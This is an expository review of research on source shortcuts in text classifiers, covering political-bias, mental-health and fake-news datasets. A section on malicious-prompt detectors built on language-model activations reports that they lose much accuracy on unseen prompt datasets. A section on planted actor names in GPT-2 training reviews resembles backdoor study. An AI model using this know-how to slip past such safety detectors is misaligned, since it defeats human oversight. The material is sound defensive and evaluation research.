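Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a requirement that is related to independence given the true label but stricter. They call a classifier counterfactually invariant to *Z* if changing only *Z* would never change its prediction. In symbols, *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)), where *X*(*z*) is the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z*. For example, a classifier of social media posts would have to give a Reddit post the same label it would have given if the same person had expressed the same thoughts on Twitter.

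Nobody can observe both versions of a naturally written post. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which patterns in ordinary data an invariant classifier must produce, and found that they depend on how the labels arose:

- If the label influences the text, as a reviewer's opinion of a film influences the review, predictions should be independent of *Z* among texts with the same true label.
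- If the text influences the label, as a review influences how many readers vote it helpful, and an outside factor affects both *Z* and the label, predictions should be independent of *Z* overall.
- If the text influences the label but *Z* and the label are correlated only because of how researchers selected the texts, the comparison should again be among texts with the same true label. This also requires that the features affected by *Z* have no bearing on the label.

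In Ding and colleagues' data, annotators read the passages and then labeled them, so the text influenced the labels. The difference between the hospitals probably came mostly from sampling, so comparing passages with the same label seems right for this data.

Veitch and colleagues planted an artificial cue in Amazon reviews to test whether enforcing the right pattern makes a classifier more invariant. They replaced common words with marked versions, such as "thexxxxx" for "the", depending on *Z*. They trained classifiers to predict the review score from data in which the cue was correlated with the score, then reversed the cue in each test review and counted how many predictions changed. When they penalised differences between predictions for reviews with the same score but different cues, 1.4% of predictions changed. When they penalised differences between cues regardless of score, the best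 result was 2.8%.

A classifier can satisfy the independence condition without being invariant to source cues. Suppose an abbreviation used only at hospital A makes a classifier miss ten of 100 drug-abuse passages there, and a different abbreviation makes it miss ten of 100 at hospital B. The two confusion matrices would have identical rows for drug abuse, but removing the abbreviations would change 20 predictions. Conversely, a classifier that reads only content will fail the test if one hospital's passages are harder to classify. Matching rows make it unlikely that the classifier generally favors one label in one source, but they can't show that it ignores source cues in every text.

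## What happens when a whole source is withheld from training?

Re-pairing requires sources that each contain more than one label. Many collections have no such sources but have several sources for each label, such as a dozen reliable publishers and a dozen unreliable ones. Researchers can then run a leave-one-source-out test, in which they train the classifier without one source and measure how well it does on that source.

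### What the gap measures

For a collection with *K* sources, the full test has four steps:

1. Set aside every text from one source.
2. Train a classifier on the texts from the other *K* − 1 sources.
3. Test it on the source set aside.
4. Start again with the next source, until each has had its turn.

The researcher compares the result with the score from a random split, in which every source appears in both the training and test data:

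gap = score with the source seen in training − score with the source withheld.

The gap measures how much a classifier benefits from having trained on other texts from the same source. If the sources had similar content, a classifier that used only content would benefit little, but a source-only baseline would benefit a lot. For example, if a collection has five reliable and five unreliable publishers, and a source-only baseline recognises the publisher 98% of the time, it will label about 98% of articles correctly on a random split. When one publisher is missing from training, the baseline can only match its articles to the training publisher they most resemble. If that resemblance has nothing to do with reliability, the baseline will label about 44% of those articles correctly, because only four of the other nine publishers share the missing publisher's label.

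The baseline would also get nearly all of one publisher's articles right and nearly all of another's wrong, so the spread of scores across publishers is worth reporting along with the average.

Withholding a source is a milder test than re-pairing, and it can miss a shortcut. If all the unreliable publishers used the same website software, a classifier could learn the software's traces and recognise them in a publisher it had never seen. A large gap does not prove there is a shortcut either, since a new source can be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to source cues.

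Ajayi and colleagues could not have run the test on their own collection, because withholding Twitter would have left the classifier with no examples of cyberbullying to learn from.

### Political leaning in the news

In *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues ran a version of this test on networks that labelled news articles as left, centre or right. They took 34,737 articles by 73 outlets from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of outlets and individual articles, and deleted author and outlet names from the texts.

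The researchers withheld 12 outlets at once instead of one at a time, and built a test set with 100 articles from each. They trained one version of each network without any articles from these outlets. For the other version, they put the outlets' remaining 5,470 articles back into the training and validation data. They tested both versions on the same 1,200 articles, so the gap between the two versions' results can't come from a difference in test difficulty.

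The researchers used BERT and an LSTM, an older and much smaller type of network that reads a text word by word. They also tried two methods of reducing reliance on the outlet:

| Training | LSTM accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test outlets seen | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| Test outlets withheld | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Withheld, with adversarial training | 40.6% | 46.2% |
| Withheld, with triplet loss | 46.4% | 51.4% |

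Always choosing the most common label would have been right 41.7% of the time, so without help neither network had learned anything useful about unfamiliar outlets. The networks that had seen the outlets also had 17% more training articles, but the extra articles are unlikely to explain the 43-point difference.

A source shortcut was available. A BERT detector trained to name the outlet chose the right one of the 73 for 80.1% of articles, compared with 10.2% for always naming the largest outlet. Only 1,080 of the 34,737 articles (3.1%) have a label that differs from their outlet's. A source-only baseline that gave every article the label of its detected outlet would therefore be right at least 77% of the time, and more often in practice, because some of the outlets that the detector confused must share a leaning. BERT's 79.8% on familiar outlets is about what such a baseline would score,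 though the comparison is rough because the detector was not tested on the same 1,200 articles.

### Adversarial training and the triplet loss

Adversarial training adds an opponent to the network. One part of the network, the encoder, turns an article into a list of numbers, and a second part predicts the political leaning from that list. The opponent tries to name the outlet from the same list. As training goes on, the opponent learns to name the outlet, while the encoder learns to make this harder without losing what it needs to predict the leaning. The encoder's goal is to minimise

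*L*(leaning) − *λL*(outlet),

where each *L* measures the error on one task and *λ* sets how much the encoder cares about defeating the opponent. The researchers tried values of *λ* from 0 to 1 and got the best results with 0.7.

The two goals conflict when the source nearly determines the label. If each outlet had only one label, a list of numbers that revealed an article's label would also rule out every outlet with a different label. The encoder could hide the outlet completely only by hiding the label too. At best, it could keep the label and hide which of the left-wing outlets, for example, an article came from.

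The triplet loss trains the encoder on three articles at a time, all on the same topic. The first is the anchor. The second, the positive example, has the same leaning as the anchor but comes from a different outlet. The third, the negative example, has a different leaning but comes from the same outlet as the anchor. The loss is

*L* = max(*D*(*a*, *p*) − *D*(*a*, *n*) + *ε*, 0),

where *a*, *p* and *n* are the encoder's lists of numbers for the three articles and *D* is the distance between two lists. The loss reaches zero once the positive example is closer to the anchor than the negative one by at least the margin *ε*. An encoder that grouped articles by outlet would put the negative example closer, so training pushes it to group them by leaning instead. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the leaning in the usual way.

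Much like re-pairing, the triplet loss gets most of its value from the few articles whose label differs from their outlet's. The anchor and the negative example in each triplet share an outlet but not a label, so at least one of them must be such an article. The dataset has only 1,080 of these articles, and the researchers built 35,017 triplets, so each article must have appeared in at least 32 triplets on average.

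For BERT, the triplet loss recovered about a third of the 43 points lost on unfamiliar outlets. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers trained each network only once and the test set contains only 12 outlets. If a network gives most of an outlet's articles the same label, the outlet counts more like one observation than like a hundred. In the extreme case, the 95% margin of error on a score from 12 outlets would be more than 25 points. Both methods helped both networks, which is somewhat reassuring.

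The researchers then deliberately gave the networks information about the outlet. They summarised the Twitter profiles of each outlet's followers, which are available even for an outlet with no articles in training. These summaries alone predicted the leaning of articles from the withheld outlets with 62.7% accuracy, better than any network that used only the articles. Adding ordinary BERT's representation of the article raised accuracy only to 63.1%, but adding the representation from BERT trained with the triplet loss raised it to 72.0%. This suggests that ordinary BERT had learned little about political language that would carry over to a new outlet. The results also show that source information can legitimately help in practice if the aim is simply to label articles correctly.

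The 1,080 unusual articles would also allow a direct test for a source shortcut, which the researchers did not run. For a left-labelled article from a right-leaning outlet, a source-only baseline would usually predict "right", while a classifier that relied on content would usually predict "left". A researcher could train the network on part of the collection, including articles from every outlet, and count how often it makes each kind of prediction on the unusual articles left out of training. If the unusual articles were evenly spread, the 1,200 test articles would include only about 37 of them, but rotating the test set through the collection would cover all 1,080.

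### Sentences that change a prediction

Chun, Choi and Kwon reused the same articles in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (2025). They say each article has its outlet's label, which is true of about 97% of them. After removing duplicates and articles of extreme length, they had 27,327 left.

To find the source cues, they trained a network to name the outlet and identified the sentence that contributed most to its answer. They deleted that sentence and repeated the process until the network gave the correct outlet a probability below 10%. Some of the sentences they found had nothing to do with the news, such as "You can unsubscribe at any time" in articles from Politico. Others followed a template, such as NPR's notes that begin "Update at" and give a time. Smaller habits also helped identify outlets, such as Fox News often using double dashes, and the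 *New York Times* and the *Washington Times* writing "Mr." before names.

The researchers then tested six types of network trained only to predict political leaning. They froze each network and trained a new final layer to name the outlet, which it did correctly for 54% to 78% of articles. This shows that the networks contained information about the outlet, but not that they used it to predict leaning.

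The next experiment is better evidence of that. Chun and colleagues added one source-cue sentence to the beginning of an otherwise unchanged article from another outlet and checked whether the predicted leaning changed. They tested each sentence on 500 articles. On average, BERT changed its prediction 62% of the time and RoBERTa 57%.

These averages overstate the effect of a typical cue, because they include only the most effective half of the stock and template sentences and the most effective 5% of sentences with smaller stylistic habits. Adding a neutral sentence in the same place would also have strengthened the experiment, by showing how often any new opening changes the prediction. But the stock sentences that appeared most often in training also tended to have more effect, which suggests that the networks learned which leaning went with each common phrase. One cue from Politico appears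 in about 250 articles, and that outlet's stock sentences changed 41% to 83% of predictions, depending on the network. A cue from The Hill appears in about 50 articles, and that outlet's stock sentences changed 6% to 18%.

Here too, adversarial training solved only part of the problem. It reduced the effect of cues from left-leaning outlets, but some of the stylistic cues from the three centre outlets still changed 79% to 91% of predictions. Chun and colleagues therefore built a network that first selects sentences that help predict an article's leaning but not its outlet. Even the most effective cues changed no more than 18% of the basic version's predictions. That version was 67.6% accurate, compared with about 80% for the ordinary networks. The ordinary networks probably got some of their extra accuracy from the shortcut, but the researchers acknowledge that their method may also discard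 sentences relevant to the article's politics. They tested it only on outlets seen in training, so it isn't clear whether it would do better on new ones.

### Malicious prompts

A detector of malicious prompts has to handle prompts from users and documents its builders never saw, so its performance on a new source matters more than its score on a random split. Fomin measured both on about 105,000 prompts from the 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious, treating each dataset as a source.

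Each of Fomin's detectors is a logistic regression that predicts whether a prompt is malicious. A language model processes the prompt, and the detector's input is the model's activations, the list of numbers that represents its internal state at the end of the user's message.

In ordinary cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, the AUROC with the language model Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996. With each dataset withheld in turn, it was 0.912. In other words, the detector ranked a benign prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs in the first case and 8.8% in the second, 22 times as often. The results were similar with three other language models:

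| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset withheld | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four cross-validation scores are nearly perfect, so no one could tell from them that the two Qwen detectors would do much worse than the others on a new dataset.

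The withheld scores pool the predictions of 17 detectors, each trained with a different dataset left out. Their scores aren't necessarily on the same scale, so 0.3 might be high for one detector and low for another. The best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing scores across detectors, rather than from a failure to separate malicious from benign prompts within a dataset.

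Accuracy on individual datasets avoids part of this problem, though it still depends on the threshold. Six datasets came with their own official test sets, which allowed Fomin to compare accuracy with the dataset seen and withheld:

| Dataset | Malicious | Seen | Withheld | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
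| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts. The detector got about a fifth of deepset's prompts wrong even when it had trained on that dataset, so the small gap there isn't a sign of success.

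The Enron result looks like a source shortcut. A detector trained with the Enron emails labelled fewer than 1% of them as malicious, but a detector trained without them labelled about 17% that way. Most of the other emails in the benchmark come from two datasets in which nearly all the prompts are malicious, so a detector trained without the Enron emails could easily have learned to label emails as malicious.

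The gap also appears in datasets that contain both labels, so single-label datasets don't fully explain it. It averaged 12.5 points across five datasets with a substantial, or nearly substantial, share of each label. Including a sixth mixed dataset, which is 95% malicious, would raise the average to 41.1 points.

When Fomin also withheld whole categories of prompts instead of single datasets, accuracy on directly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. This category has two datasets with similar prompts, so when only one was withheld, the detector could still learn from the other. A leave-one-source-out test can therefore overstate accuracy when the training data includes a source similar to the withheld one. For this reason, Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompt. Some benign datasets also share identical prompts, and removing the copies would, if anything, widen the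 gap.

### Which features depend on one dataset?

Fomin's source detector identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, and 89.1% of the time using the language model's original activations. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, such as role-play or computer code. Some of the detector's accuracy must come from content, because the datasets contain different kinds of prompts.

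To find out which features the malicious-prompt classifier used in a way that depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared its coefficients. A coefficient is the weight that the logistic regression gives a feature. Let *w*ⱼ be the coefficient of feature *j* when the classifier trains on every dataset, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when dataset *i* is missing. The feature's retention is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ *w*ⱼ).

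If a feature has a coefficient of 4 with all the data, and the lowest it gets when any one dataset is withheld is 3.6, its retention is 0.9. If withholding one dataset lowers the coefficient to 0.8, its retention is 0.2, however stable it is otherwise. A negative retention means the coefficient changed sign, so a feature that indicated malicious prompts came to indicate benign ones, or the reverse.

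Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts for Llama, and 44% were for Gemma. The share depends strongly on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

Eight of the 14 features did little to separate malicious from benign prompts. The other six were much more common in malicious prompts, so they would have looked useful to anyone who checked only their frequency. But the coefficient of one of these six fell to 3% of its original value when the Jayavibhav dataset was withheld from training.

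However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a source cue. If only one dataset contained a certain kind of malicious prompt, a feature that recognised that kind by its content would also lose its coefficient when the dataset was withheld. The same could happen if two features carried nearly the same information and the regression shifted weight from one to the other. Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on a dataset, but finding out why requires examining the feature itself.

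Fomin also removed all 14 features. The average AUROC on withheld datasets that contain both labels barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, though AUROC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Other features seem to have compensated for the missing ones, much as the Moltbook detector still recognised the platform after the researchers masked the most obvious words. The remaining features may themselves have been weaker source cues, or the gap may have another cause.

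### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways to improve performance on a withheld dataset, six with Llama and the last with Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving each dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
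| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Removing 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

The changes appear to be in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap for Llama is in AUROC, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But none of the changes is large. Adversarial training also gave unstable results, and Fomin doesn't rule out that better settings exist.

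The second remedy is the most informative. Each prompt's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fomin found the 16 directions in this space that best identified which dataset a prompt came from and removed all variation along them. The classifier then did slightly worse on new datasets on average, with effects ranging from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another. It should have done better if it had depended on these directions only as a shortcut. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference.

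Fomin concludes that the information identifying a dataset partly overlaps with the information identifying malicious prompts. The classifier's weights support this, since 9.2% of their length lay within the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones. The benchmark's design makes some overlap almost inevitable. Eleven of the 17 datasets have only one label, so any direction that separates malicious from benign prompts also helps to tell those datasets apart. Adversarial training has the same problem with single-label news outlets, because the encoder can't hide the source completely without also hiding the label.

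### Mental health posts on other platforms

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers to detect depression in individual users and tested them across platforms. The datasets listed with their code come from Twitter and Reddit. The classifiers performed substantially worse when moved to another platform, and the researchers found several confounding factors that could lead people to overestimate how well such classifiers work. More recently, *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* reported that depression detectors consistently performed worse in cross-platform tests. Its best model, MentalBERT, which Ajayi and colleagues relied on, had an F1 of 0.918 on familiar data.

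Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, give more detailed figures. They trained four language models to label posts as normal, depression, anxiety or stress, using 35,556 posts from a Kaggle collection. They then tested the models on held-out posts from the same collection, on 6,257 Reddit comments and on 2,883 tweets. Two of the four had already trained on the dataset that supplied the Reddit comments. GoEmotions-RoBERTa had trained on all of it, and Emotion-DistilRoBERTa on a mixture that included it, which may have raised their scores on the comments. These are the average AUROCs across the four labels for every model except GoEmotions-RoBERTa:

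| Model | Same collection | Reddit comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.637 | 0.603 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 | 0.685 | 0.611 |

The models were also badly overconfident. BERT labelled 46% of the tweets correctly, but its reported calibration error implies its average confidence was about 97%. The confidence of 1.000 that MentalBERT gave to some of Ajayi and colleagues' posts is therefore weak evidence that it classified them by their content.

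Ajayi and colleagues appear to have taken their four smaller mental health classes from this Kaggle collection. Its anxiety class is almost the same size as theirs, at about 3,800 posts. If so, Pall and Yadav's results are consistent with the suspicion that "restless" and other odd vocabulary made those anxiety posts easy to recognise. BERT's AUROC for anxiety was 0.988 on the collection, 0.693 on the Reddit comments and 0.628 on the tweets. A classifier that had learned the vocabulary of one dataset would show this kind of drop.

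But the test labels probably explain some of it. The Reddit comments and tweets came from datasets about emotions, and Pall and Yadav relabelled sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. A comment by someone angry at a referee would therefore be labelled as stress, and a classifier that correctly classified it as showing no mental health problem would be scored as wrong.

Pall and Yadav checked whether their conversion mattered by merging labels in several ways. Even when they merged every label except normal, the three models' AUROC was 30% to 39% lower than on the original collection, so confusion between anxiety and stress isn't the main cause. Merging doesn't address the referee example, because anger still counts as a mental health problem. Pall and Yadav acknowledge that separating the two explanations would require people to label the test posts for mental health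 directly.

The study also does not isolate the effect of a new platform. The Kaggle collection combines posts from several platforms, including Reddit and Twitter if it is the one that Ajayi and colleagues used. Pall and Yadav withheld datasets that each had their own subjects, labels and typical lengths. The training posts averaged 118 words, the Reddit comments 13.5 and the tweets 19.

The models improved considerably after a small amount of training on the new data. The researchers trained each model further on a tenth of the new dataset, either 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets, and tested it on the rest. AUROC rose by an average of 0.216 across the four models. BERT's rose from 0.642 to 0.819 on the Reddit comments. The researchers ran this experiment only once per model, so the exact gains are uncertain. The texts did contain enough information to predict the labels much better than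 the models had at first. But the extra examples taught the models both how people write in the new dataset and what its labels mean, including that anger counts as stress, so we can't tell from the gain whether the original errors came from unfamiliar writing or unfamiliar labels.

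## Does deleting the source cues settle the question?

In one popular fake-news corpus, all the real articles come from the news agency Reuters, so researchers can't withhold that source from training. They can instead delete marks of the source, such as the agency's name, and see how far the classifier's score falls. A score that hardly falls doesn't show that the classifier relied on content, because it may have used other source cues.

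### Editing the texts or retraining the classifier

A researcher can test whether a classifier uses a cue by deleting the cue from the test texts and leaving the classifier unchanged. To test how well a classifier can do without the cue, the researcher can delete it from both the training and test texts and train a new classifier. Suppose a suicide classifier relies heavily on the word "filler" to recognise posts from r/teenagers. Deleting the word from test posts would change some of its predictions, but a new classifier trained without the word might score just as well by using other habits in how the forum's members write.

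Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the two results can differ widely. They replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with a uniform colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the first fall therefore came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information. Blanking out half the words in a post could lower a text classifier's accuracy for the same reason.

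Retraining avoids this problem but can miss a cue when another carries the same information, because accuracy may not fall until the researcher has deleted both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes the reverse test, which retrains on only the selected features. Selecting only the source cues would produce a source-only baseline.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) try to keep edited texts natural by having a language model rewrite them. They first prompt a language model to propose surface patterns, each with a line of code that detects it, and keep the patterns that reliably go with one label. The rewriting model then removes a pattern while preserving the meaning, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model checks the meaning. In a sample of 100 accepted rewrites, the original label was still correct for 94.

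They tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that predicted the label in the training data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One of the strongest patterns was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of one label by ten, but neither classifier relied on it. A cue can therefore be common and predictive without affecting a particular classifier. However, the method only finds patterns that a line of code can express. The researchers acknowledge that this excludes biases of style and topic, which probably account for much of the difference between publishers.

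### Three leaks in a fake-news corpus

Verma audited the Reuters corpus mentioned above. It pairs 21,417 Reuters articles with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged, and studies that use it routinely report accuracy above 98%. The audit found three ways to predict the label without judging whether an article is true:

- **The subject field.** Each article comes with a subject, such as "worldnews". The real articles have two subjects and the fake ones have six others, so a classifier that received only this field had an F1 of 1.000.
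- **The agency's name.** "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. On these figures, a rule that called every article without the name fake would have an F1 of about 0.996.
- **Duplicates.** After an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

Verma then removed the leaks and retrained a logistic regression on weighted word counts:

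| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Title and text, with nothing else removed | 0.9935 |
| Title and text, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and text, agency's name removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and text, both removed | 0.9814 |
| The same, without the 100 strongest words | 0.9600 |
| The same, without the 1,000 strongest words | 0.9263 |

The classifier scored 0.9935 without the subject field, so the fall to 0.9814 comes from removing the other two leaks. The drop is small because the classifier had plenty of other cues. Its strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, because news agencies attribute statements to people and report when they were made. Its strongest signs of a fake article included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from how websites present pictures. These habits are so widespread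 that 543 training articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933.

Verma concludes that "the shortcut is not a token; it is a register", meaning a whole style of writing. Many of the top twenty words fit that description, but others, such as "obama", "hillary" and "minister", have more to do with topic. Nearly half the real articles are world news, while many of the fake ones are about American politics. The score that remains after cleaning could reflect style, topic or even some real difference in content, and deleting more words would not separate the three.

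### What happened when the topic changed

The audit next trained classifiers on Reuters political news and three of the fake subjects, and tested them on Reuters world news and the other three. One classifier was linear, like the logistic regression, and had the best validation score of the four linear models in the audit. The other was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

| Measure | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
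|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1 with the original class mix | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

Much of the linear model's fall in F1 comes from class-prior shift, a change in how common each label is. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the new-topic one. With so many more real articles, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. To correct for this, Verma repeatedly drew a smaller sample of the real articles to restore the original mix. F1 rose to 0.943, leaving about 5 of the 18 lost points unexplained. The classifier also got worse at the task itself, since the share of real articles it called fake rose from 0.6% to about 5.5%.

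Average precision, a summary of precision across all thresholds, depends on the class mix as well as on discrimination, but Verma treats its 5.2-point fall as a pure loss of discrimination. A better comparison is with the audit's chronological split, which trains on older articles and tests on newer ones, 11.3% of them fake. The linear model's average precision was 0.996 there, so the new topics still lowered it by about 5 points.

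DistilBERT did much worse. Its scores imply that it labelled about 77% of Reuters world news as fake. A better threshold would have raised its F1 from 0.26 to 0.80, but choosing one would have required labelled articles on the new topics. Its validation F1 was 0.9995, because the validation articles came from the same topics as the training articles. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, and its average precision was below the linear model's every time.

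Verma takes this as evidence that a more powerful model exploits the publisher's style more efficiently. The results only partly support that. All the real test articles still came from Reuters, so a classifier that had learned the agency's general style should have recognised them. DistilBERT seems to have relied on something narrower, such as the subject matter of political news or the habits of its reporters. It also received punctuation and digits, which the linear model did not. Verma argues that this advantage cannot explain its worse performance on new topics, but the extra characters may have given it more cues that failed to transfer.

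### From articles to single claims

In the last test, Verma trained the classifiers on the whole corpus and applied them to LIAR, a separate collection of political statements fact-checked by the website PolitiFact. The ROC-AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the other linear model and 0.57 for DistilBERT, while random guessing gives 0.5. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which was right 56% of the time.

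This is strong evidence that the classifiers had not learned a general ability to tell true from false, but weaker evidence about what they had learned instead. The LIAR statements average 18 words and the training articles average 415, so a classifier that judged articles by their content, such as how they supported a claim, might also fail on a single sentence. Verma acknowledges this and proposes repeating the test with full articles.

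No publisher in the corpus has both true and false articles, and deleting words doesn't change that. Verma suggests collecting retracted or corrected articles from a single outlet, so that its style would no longer predict the label.

### Baselines that see only part of the input

The subject-only classifier belongs to an older family of tests that withhold the part of the input needed to do the task properly. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) recounts that researchers in 2018 found classifiers could often tell whether a second sentence followed from a first after seeing only the second. Others found that classifiers checking claims without the evidence were competitive with those that had it.

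These baselines can show when labels follow from how a dataset was built. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) tested a classifier on a benchmark of mental health conversations, giving it only details of how the benchmark was built, such as each conversation's original dataset and template. The classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.995. Another classifier, using single words and word pairs, scored above 0.92.

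But a strong baseline that sees only part of the input does not prove that a model given the full input ignores the rest. Shao (2026) tested this in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a language model that saw only the second sentence was right 60% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. When Shao swapped the first sentences between pairs, the accuracy of four language models that saw both sentences fell by 26 to 37 points, so they had clearly been using the first sentence as well.

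A logistic regression on word counts performed just as well after the same shuffle. Someone who tested only that model might have concluded that the first sentence was irrelevant, when the model was too weak to compare the two. Shao therefore recommends repeating the test with a stronger model after a negative result. The shuffle is also harder to apply to a social media post, because the same words can carry both the content and the source cues.

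Models can also differ in how much they depend on an obvious cue. In *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from court registries, the input sometimes contains the name of the correct label, and on the tasks that looked easiest, a keyword search can find most of the answers. Masking the label names lowered the scores of eight of nine language models by up to 48 points, but Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 4. The keyword search alone could not have predicted that difference.

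### Planted cues

With natural data, researchers rarely know which cues a classifier used, but they can check how well their tests work by planting a cue themselves. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, the experiment with actors' names, used GPT-2 and film reviews cut to two sentences each. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens planted one name in positive training reviews and another in negative ones, then tried each test review with its original name and with each of the planted names.

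The table gives the average accuracy on negative reviews for four pairs of actors, calculated from the scores of the individual models:

| Training reviews with a planted name | Original name in the test review | "Positive" name in the test review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| 0.03% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| 0.3% | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| 1% | 76.8% | 3.6% |

At 0.1%, or about 25 of nearly 25,000 reviews, the effect ranged from almost nothing to 16 points depending on the actors. At 0.3%, every model lost at least 24 points. Accuracy with the original names was about the same at 1% as at 0.01%, so this loss could not be detected from it.

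Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that processed the names. GPT-2 is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that carry information from one word position to another. The researchers ran the model on a review with the planted name, then on the same review with a random name. They copied one component's output from the second run into the first and measured how much the prediction changed. If a component contributes to the shortcut, replacing its output should weaken the name's effect.

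Three attention heads in the last two layers had the most direct influence, one more than the other two. They gave the planted name extra attention and pushed the model towards the label associated with it. Earlier parts of the network, mainly in the first layer, supplied the information about the name. When the researchers copied only this pathway into runs with a random name, it reproduced 11 points of the 19.5-point drop that the "negative" name had caused on positive reviews. The rest of the effect must have come through other pathways.

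Switching off the heads cut the average loss caused by misleading names from about 30 points to 6, and barely changed accuracy on reviews with their original names. This is better evidence than a source detector could provide, because it shows that the model used the name and roughly how. But when the planted names were rarer, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer responded differently to the planted name than to a random one. A publisher's style, spread over hundreds of common words, would probably be even harder to trace to a few heads.

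### What word attribution can and cannot show

Most researchers use a simpler method called attribution, which scores each word in a text by its influence on the prediction. SHAP, one of the best-known versions, hides different combinations of words and calculates how much each word changes the output on average. A high score for an outlet's name is a good reason to suspect a source shortcut, but a low score doesn't rule one out, because the method may have missed it.

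Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested four other attribution methods on planted cues. They inserted special tokens into sentiment and toxicity datasets, so that the label depended on a single token, on a token that counted only beside another, or on the order of two tokens. The classifiers learned these rules almost perfectly. A good method should therefore have given the planted tokens its highest scores. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted ones, from the worst to the best of nine combinations of dataset and rule:

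| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71–1.00 | 0.47–0.99 |
| LIME | 0.66–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

The first three methods measure how the output responds to small changes in a word's numerical representation. LIME deletes random words and fits a simple model to the results. The table uses one good setting for each of the last two methods, and some other settings did much worse. No method was best for both networks, and a method that succeeded with one token did not necessarily succeed with two.

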